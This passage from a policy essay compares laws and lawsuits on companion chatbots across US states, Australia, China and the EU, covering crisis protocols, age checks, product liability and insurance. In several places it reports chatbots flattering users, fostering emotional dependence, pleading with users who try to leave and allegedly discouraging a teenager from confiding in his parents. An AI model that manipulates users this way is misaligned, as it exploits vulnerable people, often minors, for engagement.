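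California's law also combines a crisis protocol with reminders, but requires most of the reminders only for minors. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an adult gets a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, every three hours, repeat this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. For users of every age, the crisis protocol must aim to stop the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content, and the operator must publish its details.

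The two states enforce their laws differently. In California, a user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, the attorney general brings the case, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under both laws, but Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* says that New York's law gives them no such right.

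From July 2027, Californian operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. Fraser and colleagues consider this reporting too narrow and doubt that private lawsuits can make up for it, because suing takes money, time and a tolerance for stress that injured people may not have. They also note that neither state requires age checks.

A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier, stronger version of SB 243 that prohibited reward systems that foster addictive use and required regular audits by independent third parties. Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California supported that version, and an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it. The final law contains neither provision.

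### A three-hour conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a chatbot at 7 pm for help with chemistry homework, the company knows her age, and both laws cover the product. Coverage is less certain in New York than in California, because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which might describe a general-purpose assistant.

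| Time | What she writes | New York requires | California requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | A question about chemistry | A notice that the chatbot is not human | A notice that the chatbot is AI |
| 8.00 | That her friends have stopped talking to her | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9.00 | That everything is pointless and nobody would miss her | A crisis referral, if this counts as suicidal thinking | A crisis referral, if this counts as suicidal thinking |
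| 9.40 | That she is thinking about suicide | A crisis referral | A crisis referral |
| 10.00 | More of the same | A second notice that the chatbot is not human | A reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |

The message at 9.00 is the hard case. Both laws refer to suicidal ideation, but neither defines it. A school counsellor would probably ask her directly what she meant, but a company whose software looks only for explicit statements could argue that she had expressed no suicidal thoughts. New York's attorney general could reply that software this crude falls short of "reasonable efforts". The Californian law has no equivalent phrase for detection, though it requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

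At 9.40 both laws clearly require a referral, but nothing more. The company doesn't have to end the conversation, alert a parent or bring in a member of staff, so she can dismiss the notice and keep typing. The reminder at 10.00 depends only on time, so she would have received the same one if she had spent the whole evening on chemistry.

She would lose some of this protection if the story changed slightly. If she closed the app at 9.50 and came back at 10.10, the company could say that a new interaction had begun and restart the three-hour clock, since neither statute defines a "continuing" interaction. If she had given her age as 19, California would not require the reminder. SB 243 does not require operators to check ages, and an operator that never learns a user's age has fewer duties towards her.

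### Utah's rules on selling and sharing

Utah's HB 452 addresses a conflict of interest that crisis protocols do not. Someone who tells a chatbot that she can't sleep is a good prospect for a company selling sleep aids. According to Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI amendments targeted at mental health chatbots and generative AI*, suppliers may not use what a user writes to choose which product to advertise, or to decide whether to show an advertisement for anything other than the chatbot itself. Alston & Bird adds that suppliers may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information, with exceptions such as transfers to a health provider with the user's consent. The chatbot may still recommend a licensed professional.

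Utah's law applies to chatbots that hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. It excludes tools with scripted replies, according to Mondaq's *New Utah AI laws change disclosure requirements and identity protections*. Utah permits products that Illinois and Nevada restrict, but attaches conditions. Under the Utah Legislature's *13-72a-203 Disclosure requirements* (2025), the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a gap of more than seven days and whenever the user asks.

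In Utah, a supplier accused by the state of a violation can also defend itself by showing that it wrote a policy meeting the law's requirements, filed it with the state's consumer protection division and followed it. The regulator can then compare the policy with the product, although a small company could copy a good policy more easily than it could carry one out.

Utah's law has no age lock. Its disclosures and advertising limits would be what Fraser and colleagues call relational measures, and its filed policy would be an accountability measure, though Fraser and colleagues did not assess the law themselves.

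### Australia's risk tiers

Australia regulates chatbots according to what they can produce. eSafety's *Schedule 6- Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) covers services that let people use AI to generate material and that could produce pornography, self-harm material, graphic violence or instructions for violence. A service falls outside this category if its controls make the risk immaterial. Companion features inside social media come under a separate code, according to HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025).

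A company must assess in writing how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of restricted material with its service. No assessment is needed if the service exists mainly to generate such material, because the code automatically treats it as high-risk. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is moderate, Fraser and colleagues explain, it can choose between age checks and safeguards that reduce the harmful output. Adults keep access to legal material. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* that a company can check a user's age at login or when the user asks for restricted material.

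A company with a high-risk service must also reassess its safeguards before any change likely to make the risk to children significantly worse. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 might not have triggered this duty, because a chatbot can become more flattering without becoming more likely to produce the material the code restricts. Fraser and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, saying that the code has strong locks, blocks and accountability measures but few measures that deal with the user's relationship with the chatbot. They suggest that eSafety could add some through guidance, which companies have to consider in their risk assessments.

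They nevertheless consider Australia's method the most promising of those they compared. Industry drafted the code and the regulator can enforce it, so the method combines technical knowledge with legal force, though close cooperation may leave the regulator too sympathetic to the companies. The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face. These platforms must have terms that require their customers to obey Australian content law, and must enforce those terms. A small app-maker that has never heard of eSafety may therefore still have to follow the rules under its supplier's terms.

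The code requires a compliance report only when eSafety asks for one in writing, which is a weaker duty than the annual reporting Fraser and colleagues describe. eSafety can make its first request no earlier than 12 months after the code's start date. Baker McKenzie's *Australia Phase 2 Online Safety Codes Registered by eSafety Commissioner* (2025) gives that date as 9 March 2026, so no company has to report before March 2027.

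Some companies changed their products before then. In October 2025 the regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected users. It found that none had meaningful age checks, and that only Character.AI directed users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. Character.AI then introduced age assurance for Australians and removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai put its companions behind a subscription and Nomi promised better age checks. The notices preceded the code, so the code was not solely responsible for these changes, and nobody measured whether the children concerned were better off. Still, the companies were able to restrict who used their models even though they could not predict the models' output.

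### China's rules on dependence

China's final measures regulate the relationship between user and chatbot more closely than any of the other rules. Five departments published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. A homework helper or work assistant is exempt as long as it doesn't provide such interaction.

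City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that many of the duties concern attachment. Article 8 prohibits companies from pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence and damages their real relationships, which comes close to a legal ban on sycophancy. Article 10 forbids companies to make it a goal of their service to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Companies must send every user a reminder after each two hours of continuous use, and must also give users who show signs of dependence a prominent notice that they are talking to AI. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot may not try to prolong the conversation.

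Under the measures, companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to a child under 14. Companies must also identify minors and move them to a mode with time limits and parental controls.

The 15-year-old in the example would therefore have had more protection under China's rules, if they covered her chatbot. Extreme emotional swings are enough to require a calming reply that encourages the user to seek help, so her message at 9.00 might have required one. Once she clearly indicated a risk to her life, the company would have had to intervene and contact her guardian. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a December 2025 draft that would also have required a human operator to step in when a user spoke of suicide. The final text omits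 this requirement.

These protections depend on companies reading private conversations for signs of distress and keeping emergency contacts on file. Some users, especially teenagers who are afraid of their parents, may respond by hiding what they feel. Article 8 prohibits content that conflicts with "socialist core values", so the same rules that protect users from manipulation also require companies to censor political content.

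On accountability, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a company must submit a safety assessment before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for this assessment before listing the product. But the company does the assessment itself, and the authorities mainly review the paperwork.

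The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also argue, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, that the definitions are imprecise and that the measures identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They would add a person's mental state. Fraser and colleagues criticise Western rules on similar grounds, arguing that vulnerability depends on circumstances such as isolation or a recent loss, as well as on age.

### Articles 5 and 50 of the EU AI Act

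The European Union's AI Act has no special rules for companion chatbots. Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is already obvious. Fraser and colleagues say that the Act treated companion chatbots as a "low-risk" application, subject only to basic transparency duties. The Act does not require repeated reminders or a crisis protocol, and the exception for obvious cases may cover any app that openly sells itself as an AI friend.

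Article 5 is broader and much harder to apply. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again with tests of distorted behaviour and significant harm.

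Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user who wants to cancel his subscription that it will be heartbroken, and he stays. A regulator would have to show that the plea impaired his judgement, that he would otherwise have left and that significant harm was likely, but not that the company intended to distort his decision. Another month's fee is unlikely to count as significant harm. Years of emotional dependence might, but researchers still lack the evidence about effects on users needed to prove that the chatbot caused it, so the Act's largest fines apply to the conduct that is hardest to prove.

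Article 50 is a relational measure in the three-part scheme. Article 5 could also cover much of the relationship between user and chatbot, but neither article specifically requires companies to act when a user is in distress.

### Gradual distress and outdated rules

The main objection to written rules is that distress often builds up without the explicit statement that triggers a duty. Peart and colleagues found that most models did far worse when signs of distress came out gradually. The conversations they studied resemble the girl's evening more than a single alarming message does. Fraser and colleagues likewise argue that harm rarely comes from one isolated remark. A written trigger can make matters worse if engineers focus on detecting the phrases that create legal liability and neglect the hours before those phrases appear.

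Legislators can broaden the conditions that trigger an intervention, as China did by including extreme emotional swings. But these are common in ordinary adolescence, so there will be more false alarms. Showing a user a helpline number unnecessarily does little harm, but calling a teenager's parent unnecessarily may do a good deal. It makes sense to set a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for intrusive ones, which is roughly how the Chinese measures work.

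Written rules also turn today's guesses into law. New York and California chose three hours for their reminders and China chose two, without explaining either figure in the texts. Researchers have not settled whether such reminders help. Fraser and colleagues doubt that reminders are enough, because people can know that a chatbot is a machine and still become attached to it.

Supporters of written rules reply that legislators can revise them. According to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026), the California Senate passed a bill to amend the central section of SB 243 within a month of the law taking effect, and an Assembly committee approved the bill 12 to 1 on 1 July 2026. California brought back independent audits that September through SB 1119. Utah gave its broader AI law an expiry date, so legislators must reconsider it, although they have already extended it once.

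Revising a rule improves it only if someone learns how the old one worked. California's annual reports will contain the number of referrals and descriptions of the protocols, and the statute forbids operators to include anything else. If referrals double, the state will not know whether more users were in distress, the detection software became more sensitive or the same people triggered it repeatedly. Nor will it know whether anyone called the helpline. A better reporting rule would at least require companies to test their detection software on realistic conversations and publish how often it fails.

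Rules can also target a chatbot's design, which avoids the problem of detecting distress. A company knows whether its chatbot sends unprompted messages, plays a romantic partner for children or pleads with users who try to leave, and an inspector can check for all of these. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* takes this approach. The bill would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors, and its section on rulemaking could allow officials to fill in details without a new statute each time.

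Design rules work best for features that a company adds deliberately and can remove. Flattery is harder to regulate this way because training can produce it unintentionally, as happened at OpenAI. A legislature can ban excessive flattery, as China in effect has, but it still has to specify how much is excessive and how a company should measure it.

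## The case for liability and a general duty of care

Under a liability system, companies design their chatbots as they like, and when a user is injured, a court decides whether the company was at fault or its product defective and, if so, what it must pay. Nobody has to specify in advance how much flattery is excessive. Supporters expect the prospect of paying damages to make companies careful, even about dangers that no legislator has thought of.

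In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when liability works better than rules set in advance. He assumed that a firm takes a precaution only if it costs less than the damages the firm expects to avoid paying. If every firm understood its risks and always paid for the harm it caused, it would take all the precautions worth taking, and regulation would add nothing. In Shavell's account, how much regulation adds in practice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay, whether anyone will sue it, and what each system costs to run.

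### Shavell's four factors

Liability has an advantage over regulation when a firm knows more than the regulator about its risks, because it gives the firm a reason to act on what it knows. AI companies do know more, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to listen to testers like those who felt uneasy about OpenAI's April 2025 update. But the advantage is smaller than for a chemical plant, because chatbot makers can't reliably predict how their own products will behave, and fear of lawsuits may keep them from studying their users.

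A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so one that could cause harm far beyond its assets has too little reason to be careful. OpenAI and Google could pay large damages, but a small company that runs a companion app on a rented model often could not.

Firms also avoid paying damages when victims can't tell what harmed them, or when each loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Chatbots leave unusually good evidence because conversations are usually saved, and parents have found their child's chats on a phone after the child's death. But a user who gradually drifted away from friends may never blame the chatbot, and few lawyers would take the case. Lawsuits therefore concentrate on deaths and psychotic episodes, while milder harms, which may be far more common, go uncompensated.

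Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator also has to inspect firms that do no harm. But chatbot cases are expensive. In papers filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers expected to search terabytes of data and question many witnesses. Cases can also overlap. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let one suit proceed alongside a similar case in state court.

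Shavell concluded that knowledge and administrative costs generally favour liability, that the risks of injurers being unable to pay or escaping suit favour regulation, and that many activities need both. Chatbots seem to need both. Liability suits severe injuries caused by a rich company, while regulation suits small companies and harm that users don't notice.

### What an injured user has to prove

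A negligence claim requires that the company owed the user a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused an injury the law recognises. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. If better crisis detection cost $2 million and removed a 5% chance of a $100 million loss (invented figures), leaving it out would be negligent because the expected saving of $5 million exceeds the cost. In a chatbot case, both sides would have to argue about *P* without good data.

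Product liability can apply even to a company that was careful. In a design defect claim, the user argues that the whole product line was unsafe as designed. In California, the user can argue either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. If the user makes the second argument and shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, as advocates of restriction want, but only after someone has been hurt.

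Many other states require the injured person to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that this requirement fits language models badly, because no programmer wrote the sentence that caused the harm.

Plaintiffs have responded by challenging the product's features instead of particular sentences the model wrote. The California court filings list a memory that accumulates intimate details, a humanlike manner, heightened sycophancy, and a persistent effort to keep the conversation going. A company can remove or weaken each of these without understanding how the model chose a particular word. OpenAI's return to the previous version after the April 2025 update shows that a safer design existed.

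In a claim for failure to warn, the injured person must show that the company knew or should have known about the danger, and that a warning would have made a difference. A company can meet this duty cheaply with a notice that users may ignore, so the duty alone probably does little to make chatbots safer.

### Why causation is hard to prove after a suicide

A court first asks whether the death would have happened without the company's conduct or, in California, whether that conduct was a substantial factor in it. It then asks whether the link is close enough to justify holding the company responsible. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke this link, but they made exceptions, such as when the defendant had custody of the person or a special duty to prevent the death. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* adds that many factors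 influence any suicide, so courts have to settle causation case by case.

OpenAI has relied on this difficulty in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. The company said that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. His parents allege that the chatbot also discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but no one acted on them. Both accounts could be true, and the referrals are evidence both that ChatGPT offered help and that the system had detected the danger.

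Lawyers may look for cases with fewer competing explanations for the harm. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that sues technology companies, announced a suit against OpenAI over a 15-year-old. The group said the teenager had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation had found no family or emotional cause. If this is right, it removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, though the lack of another known cause does not prove that the chatbot was responsible.

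Better research would help only some plaintiffs. Researchers don't have the real figures, but suppose that in some group 2 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year without a chatbot and 3 in 100,000 with one. The chatbot would account for one death in three, but each family could show only a 33% chance that it had made the difference, and civil courts require more than 50%. If the families had no other evidence, the company would pay for none of the deaths. If the chatbot instead tripled the risk, each family could show a 67% chance, and the company would pay for all of the deaths, including those that would have happened anyway. A chat transcript can change the probability in an individual case, but a regulator can act on the average without one.

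### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year after becoming attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had once worked.

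On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, largely refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would justify a claim, so the ruling established no facts about the death. Its main holdings were that the app could count as a product, that the defendants owed a duty of care, and that Google could be liable as the maker of a component (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*).

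Conway found a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and in July she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately.

The defendants settled in January 2026, before any trial. On 6 January the parties in a related Colorado case told their court they too had an agreement in principle. Settlement spared the families years of litigation, but it also meant no jury weighed the evidence on causation and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but are not bound by it.

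### Raine and the coordinated cases in California

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). More families and users later filed cases in several Californian counties, some over suicides and others over delusions in people who survived.

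Seven of these plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage the cases together. OpenAI supported them, but the Raines and the plaintiff in another case objected. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 cases, including *Raine*, under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). He also suspended the cases until the court system had assigned a coordinating judge, which stopped OpenAI from challenging the complaints in the meantime. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings and repeated searches through the same documents, but it can delay a family whose case is further along.

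Plaintiffs had filed about two dozen suits by a hearing on 24 July, and their lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge was only starting to plan the litigation, which could take years. Tech Justice Law filed four more suits with its partners in October and expected new cases to join the proceeding. Much of the litigation centres on GPT-4o, so a verdict may concern a product several generations out of date.

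### Product, protected speech or Section 230

Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. Courts disagree about similar claims against social media. In 2023, a Californian court held that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge examined each feature separately. The distinction matters because strict liability generally applies only to products. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service".

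The legal scholar Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that the distinction between app and content is illusory because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He has a point about sycophancy, which is a tendency in the chatbot's words. The distinction is clearer for age checks or unprompted messages, which a company can change without altering any opinion the chatbot expresses. Goldman also argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks because the US Constitution forbade governments to require them. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which weakens that argument at least for sexual roleplay.

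The First Amendment, which protects free speech from government interference, is a bigger threat to these suits. AEI argues that if it covers chatbot output, most injury claims would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the company could have raised the defence again later in the case.

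Civil-liberties groups want courts to treat chatbot output as protected speech. EFF, which campaigns for digital rights, warns that without this protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. But a court could protect political opinions from censorship and still allow a claim over what a company's product said to a suicidal child. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, notes that the law leaves some speech unprotected, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

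A federal court in Florida may rule on the question next. A widow sued OpenAI there after a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

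Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for content that other people provide. Conway's ruling did not depend on it, and in May 2026 National Law Review still described it as an argument that AI companies might raise. This defence looks weak for chatbots because the company's own model writes the reply, though a company could argue that the model draws on other people's text. Even social media companies cannot always rely on Section 230 against claims about design. In February 2026 a Californian judge tentatively refused to apply it to allegations that TikTok's features were addictive (Bloomberg Law, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026).

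### The state suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, filing a ten-count complaint that also names Sam Altman personally. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state alleges deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 young users as one violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

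Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states cite, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app. They also present some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update suggests the sycophancy was a mistake, so the states may find it easier to prove that the company knew about it than that it intended it.

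Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that OpenAI "knows that ChatGPT is harming children", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). In its complaint, Oregon says that OpenAI often fails to confirm parental consent for users under 18, and that users can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, a version introduced in August.

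Deception claims avoid most of the difficulties families face. Consumer protection laws cover services as well as products. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements about its product. A state can also usually seek penalties without proving that a false statement caused a particular death. Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit (*Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

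These claims may not make chatbots safer, because a company can respond by changing only its advertising. A firm that openly described its companion app as risky would be hard to sue for deception, however badly the app behaved. The states must also show that OpenAI's assurances were false or misleading, which still depends on how safe ChatGPT is.

OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders, and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the October complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens. But Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

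In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The suits against OpenAI repeat much of the case against Meta, alleging that the company built a product to hold children's attention, assured parents that it was safe, and collected children's data without proper consent. The settlement gave the states reason to expect that coordinated suits could win money and product changes without a final judgment on the hardest legal questions. But it bound only Meta, so competitors could keep features that Meta had to give up.

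### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026), so lawsuits were only part of the cause. The company had settled with Garcia, but Kentucky was suing it over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, and Pennsylvania was suing it over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors.

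BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) reported that Character.AI put its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and other bidders could offer more. Character.AI expected to complete its asset sale by early December and said it would close the service if it found no buyer.

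In an American bankruptcy, most private lawsuits against the company stop automatically, and injured users have to claim a share of whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. States can usually continue their cases but cannot freely collect damages. A court can also let a buyer take the assets free of the seller's debts, so the buyer can keep using the technology without having to pay for the harm it has already done.

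The prospect of bankruptcy weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm long before the firm goes bankrupt. Suppose a firm with assets of $20 million runs a companion chatbot that has a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm. A $5 million safeguard would reduce that chance to 2%. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that every victim sues and wins.

| | Expected cost to everyone | Expected cost to the firm, uninsured | Cost to the firm, fully insured |
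|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $20 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Safeguard | $9 million | $5.3 million | $9 million |

The safeguard prevents $16 million of expected harm for $5 million, so the firm ought to install it. But an uninsured firm can lose only its $20 million. Without the safeguard, it has a 10% chance of losing that, for an expected cost of $2 million. With the safeguard, it spends $5 million and has a 2% chance of losing the remaining $15 million, for an expected cost of $5.3 million. The firm is therefore better off leaving the safeguard out.

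Insurance can correct this. An insurer that has to pay the full $200 million would charge at least $20 million for cover without the safeguard and $4 million with it. The firm would then pay $9 million for the safeguard and the premium together, instead of spending everything it owned on the premium alone. Legislators would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a firm has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

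The scheme also depends on insurers being able to check the safeguard and estimate the risk, but they have no better data on chatbots than regulators do. One faulty update can affect every user at once, whereas car insurers rely on accidents happening separately. Insurers have been cautious, and in 2026 the American data company Verisk began offering them standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

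Insurance doesn't help either when victims don't sue. If successful claims covered only a quarter of the harm in the example, the premium would be $5 million without the safeguard and $1 million with it. The safeguard would cost the firm $5 million and save it only $4 million in premiums, so the firm would leave it out again.

Another remedy is to hold a richer company liable as well, as Garcia tried to do with Google. A supplier that might have to pay for its customers' failures would have good reason to check what they build. Goldman objects that model-makers might respond by refusing to let outside developers use their models, which would concentrate the industry further.

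### A statutory duty of care

Advocates of a statutory duty of care want to keep the flexibility of negligence law without waiting for judges to decide whether it covers chatbots. Fraser and colleagues support such a duty, as does *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group asks Congress to require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when they design, develop and operate chatbots. Companies would also have to test for risks to minors and publish the results, neither of which federal law specifically requires now.

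A general duty of care could close a gap left by the written rules in New York and California. The 15-year-old's message at 9 pm might not have triggered either law, but under the duty a court would ask what a reasonable company would have done over the whole evening, knowing her age and what she had already said. The duty could also cover dependence or flattery, which are hard to define in a statute. If a regulator could enforce the duty, it could act before anyone was injured.

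Critics object that a general duty of care is too vague. A company cannot easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable, and people who know that a conversation ended in a death tend to see the warning signs as more obvious than they were. The company might respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness, which would look cautious in court but could leave users with nobody to talk to. Small firms may also leave the market if they cannot pay lawyers to interpret the duty, as large firms can.

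These objections are strongest against a duty with no further guidance. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a partial solution. It places general duties on online platforms and has the regulator, Ofcom, publish codes of practice. A platform that follows the recommended measures counts as having met the corresponding duties. A similar arrangement for chatbots would give companies more certainty, but the same gaps in knowledge would make it hard to write a good code of practice.

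Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that its proposal would probably have caught problems in the product. This is plausible, because outsiders found the fault by testing. The duty of care would help with problems the tests don't cover only if fear of liability made the company look harder.

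### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled some questions that American courts are still debating. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when users access it over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new one. Putting a major new model behind an existing chatbot might count, but courts will have to decide how large a change is enough.

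The directive allows claims for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user who developed a diagnosed depressive or psychotic illness could therefore claim even without a physical injury. Someone who became lonelier or emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot probably could not, unless a doctor recognised the result as an illness. The mildest and perhaps most common harms go uncompensated, as in the United States.

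Claimants still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. The directive makes a claim easier to prove in two ways. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

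These presumptions suit a product that even its maker cannot fully explain. They may help less after a suicide, where much of the uncertainty concerns the person's life rather than the software. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for a flattering chatbot after the publicity about sycophancy in 2025.

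The European rules don't settle whether a chatbot's bad advice is a product defect or just information, a question that resembles Conway's distinction between app and ideas. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that the same reasoning covers its model's advice. An injured user could reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, adapts to her, retains what she said last week and answers her at any hour.

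## The case for audits, standards and monitoring

Bans, rules and lawsuits depend on facts that hardly anyone outside the companies has. A legislature can require crisis detection without knowing how often the detection fails, and a jury may have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a death without knowing the base rate. Supporters of audits and monitoring conclude that governments should first require companies to produce this information and let outsiders check it.

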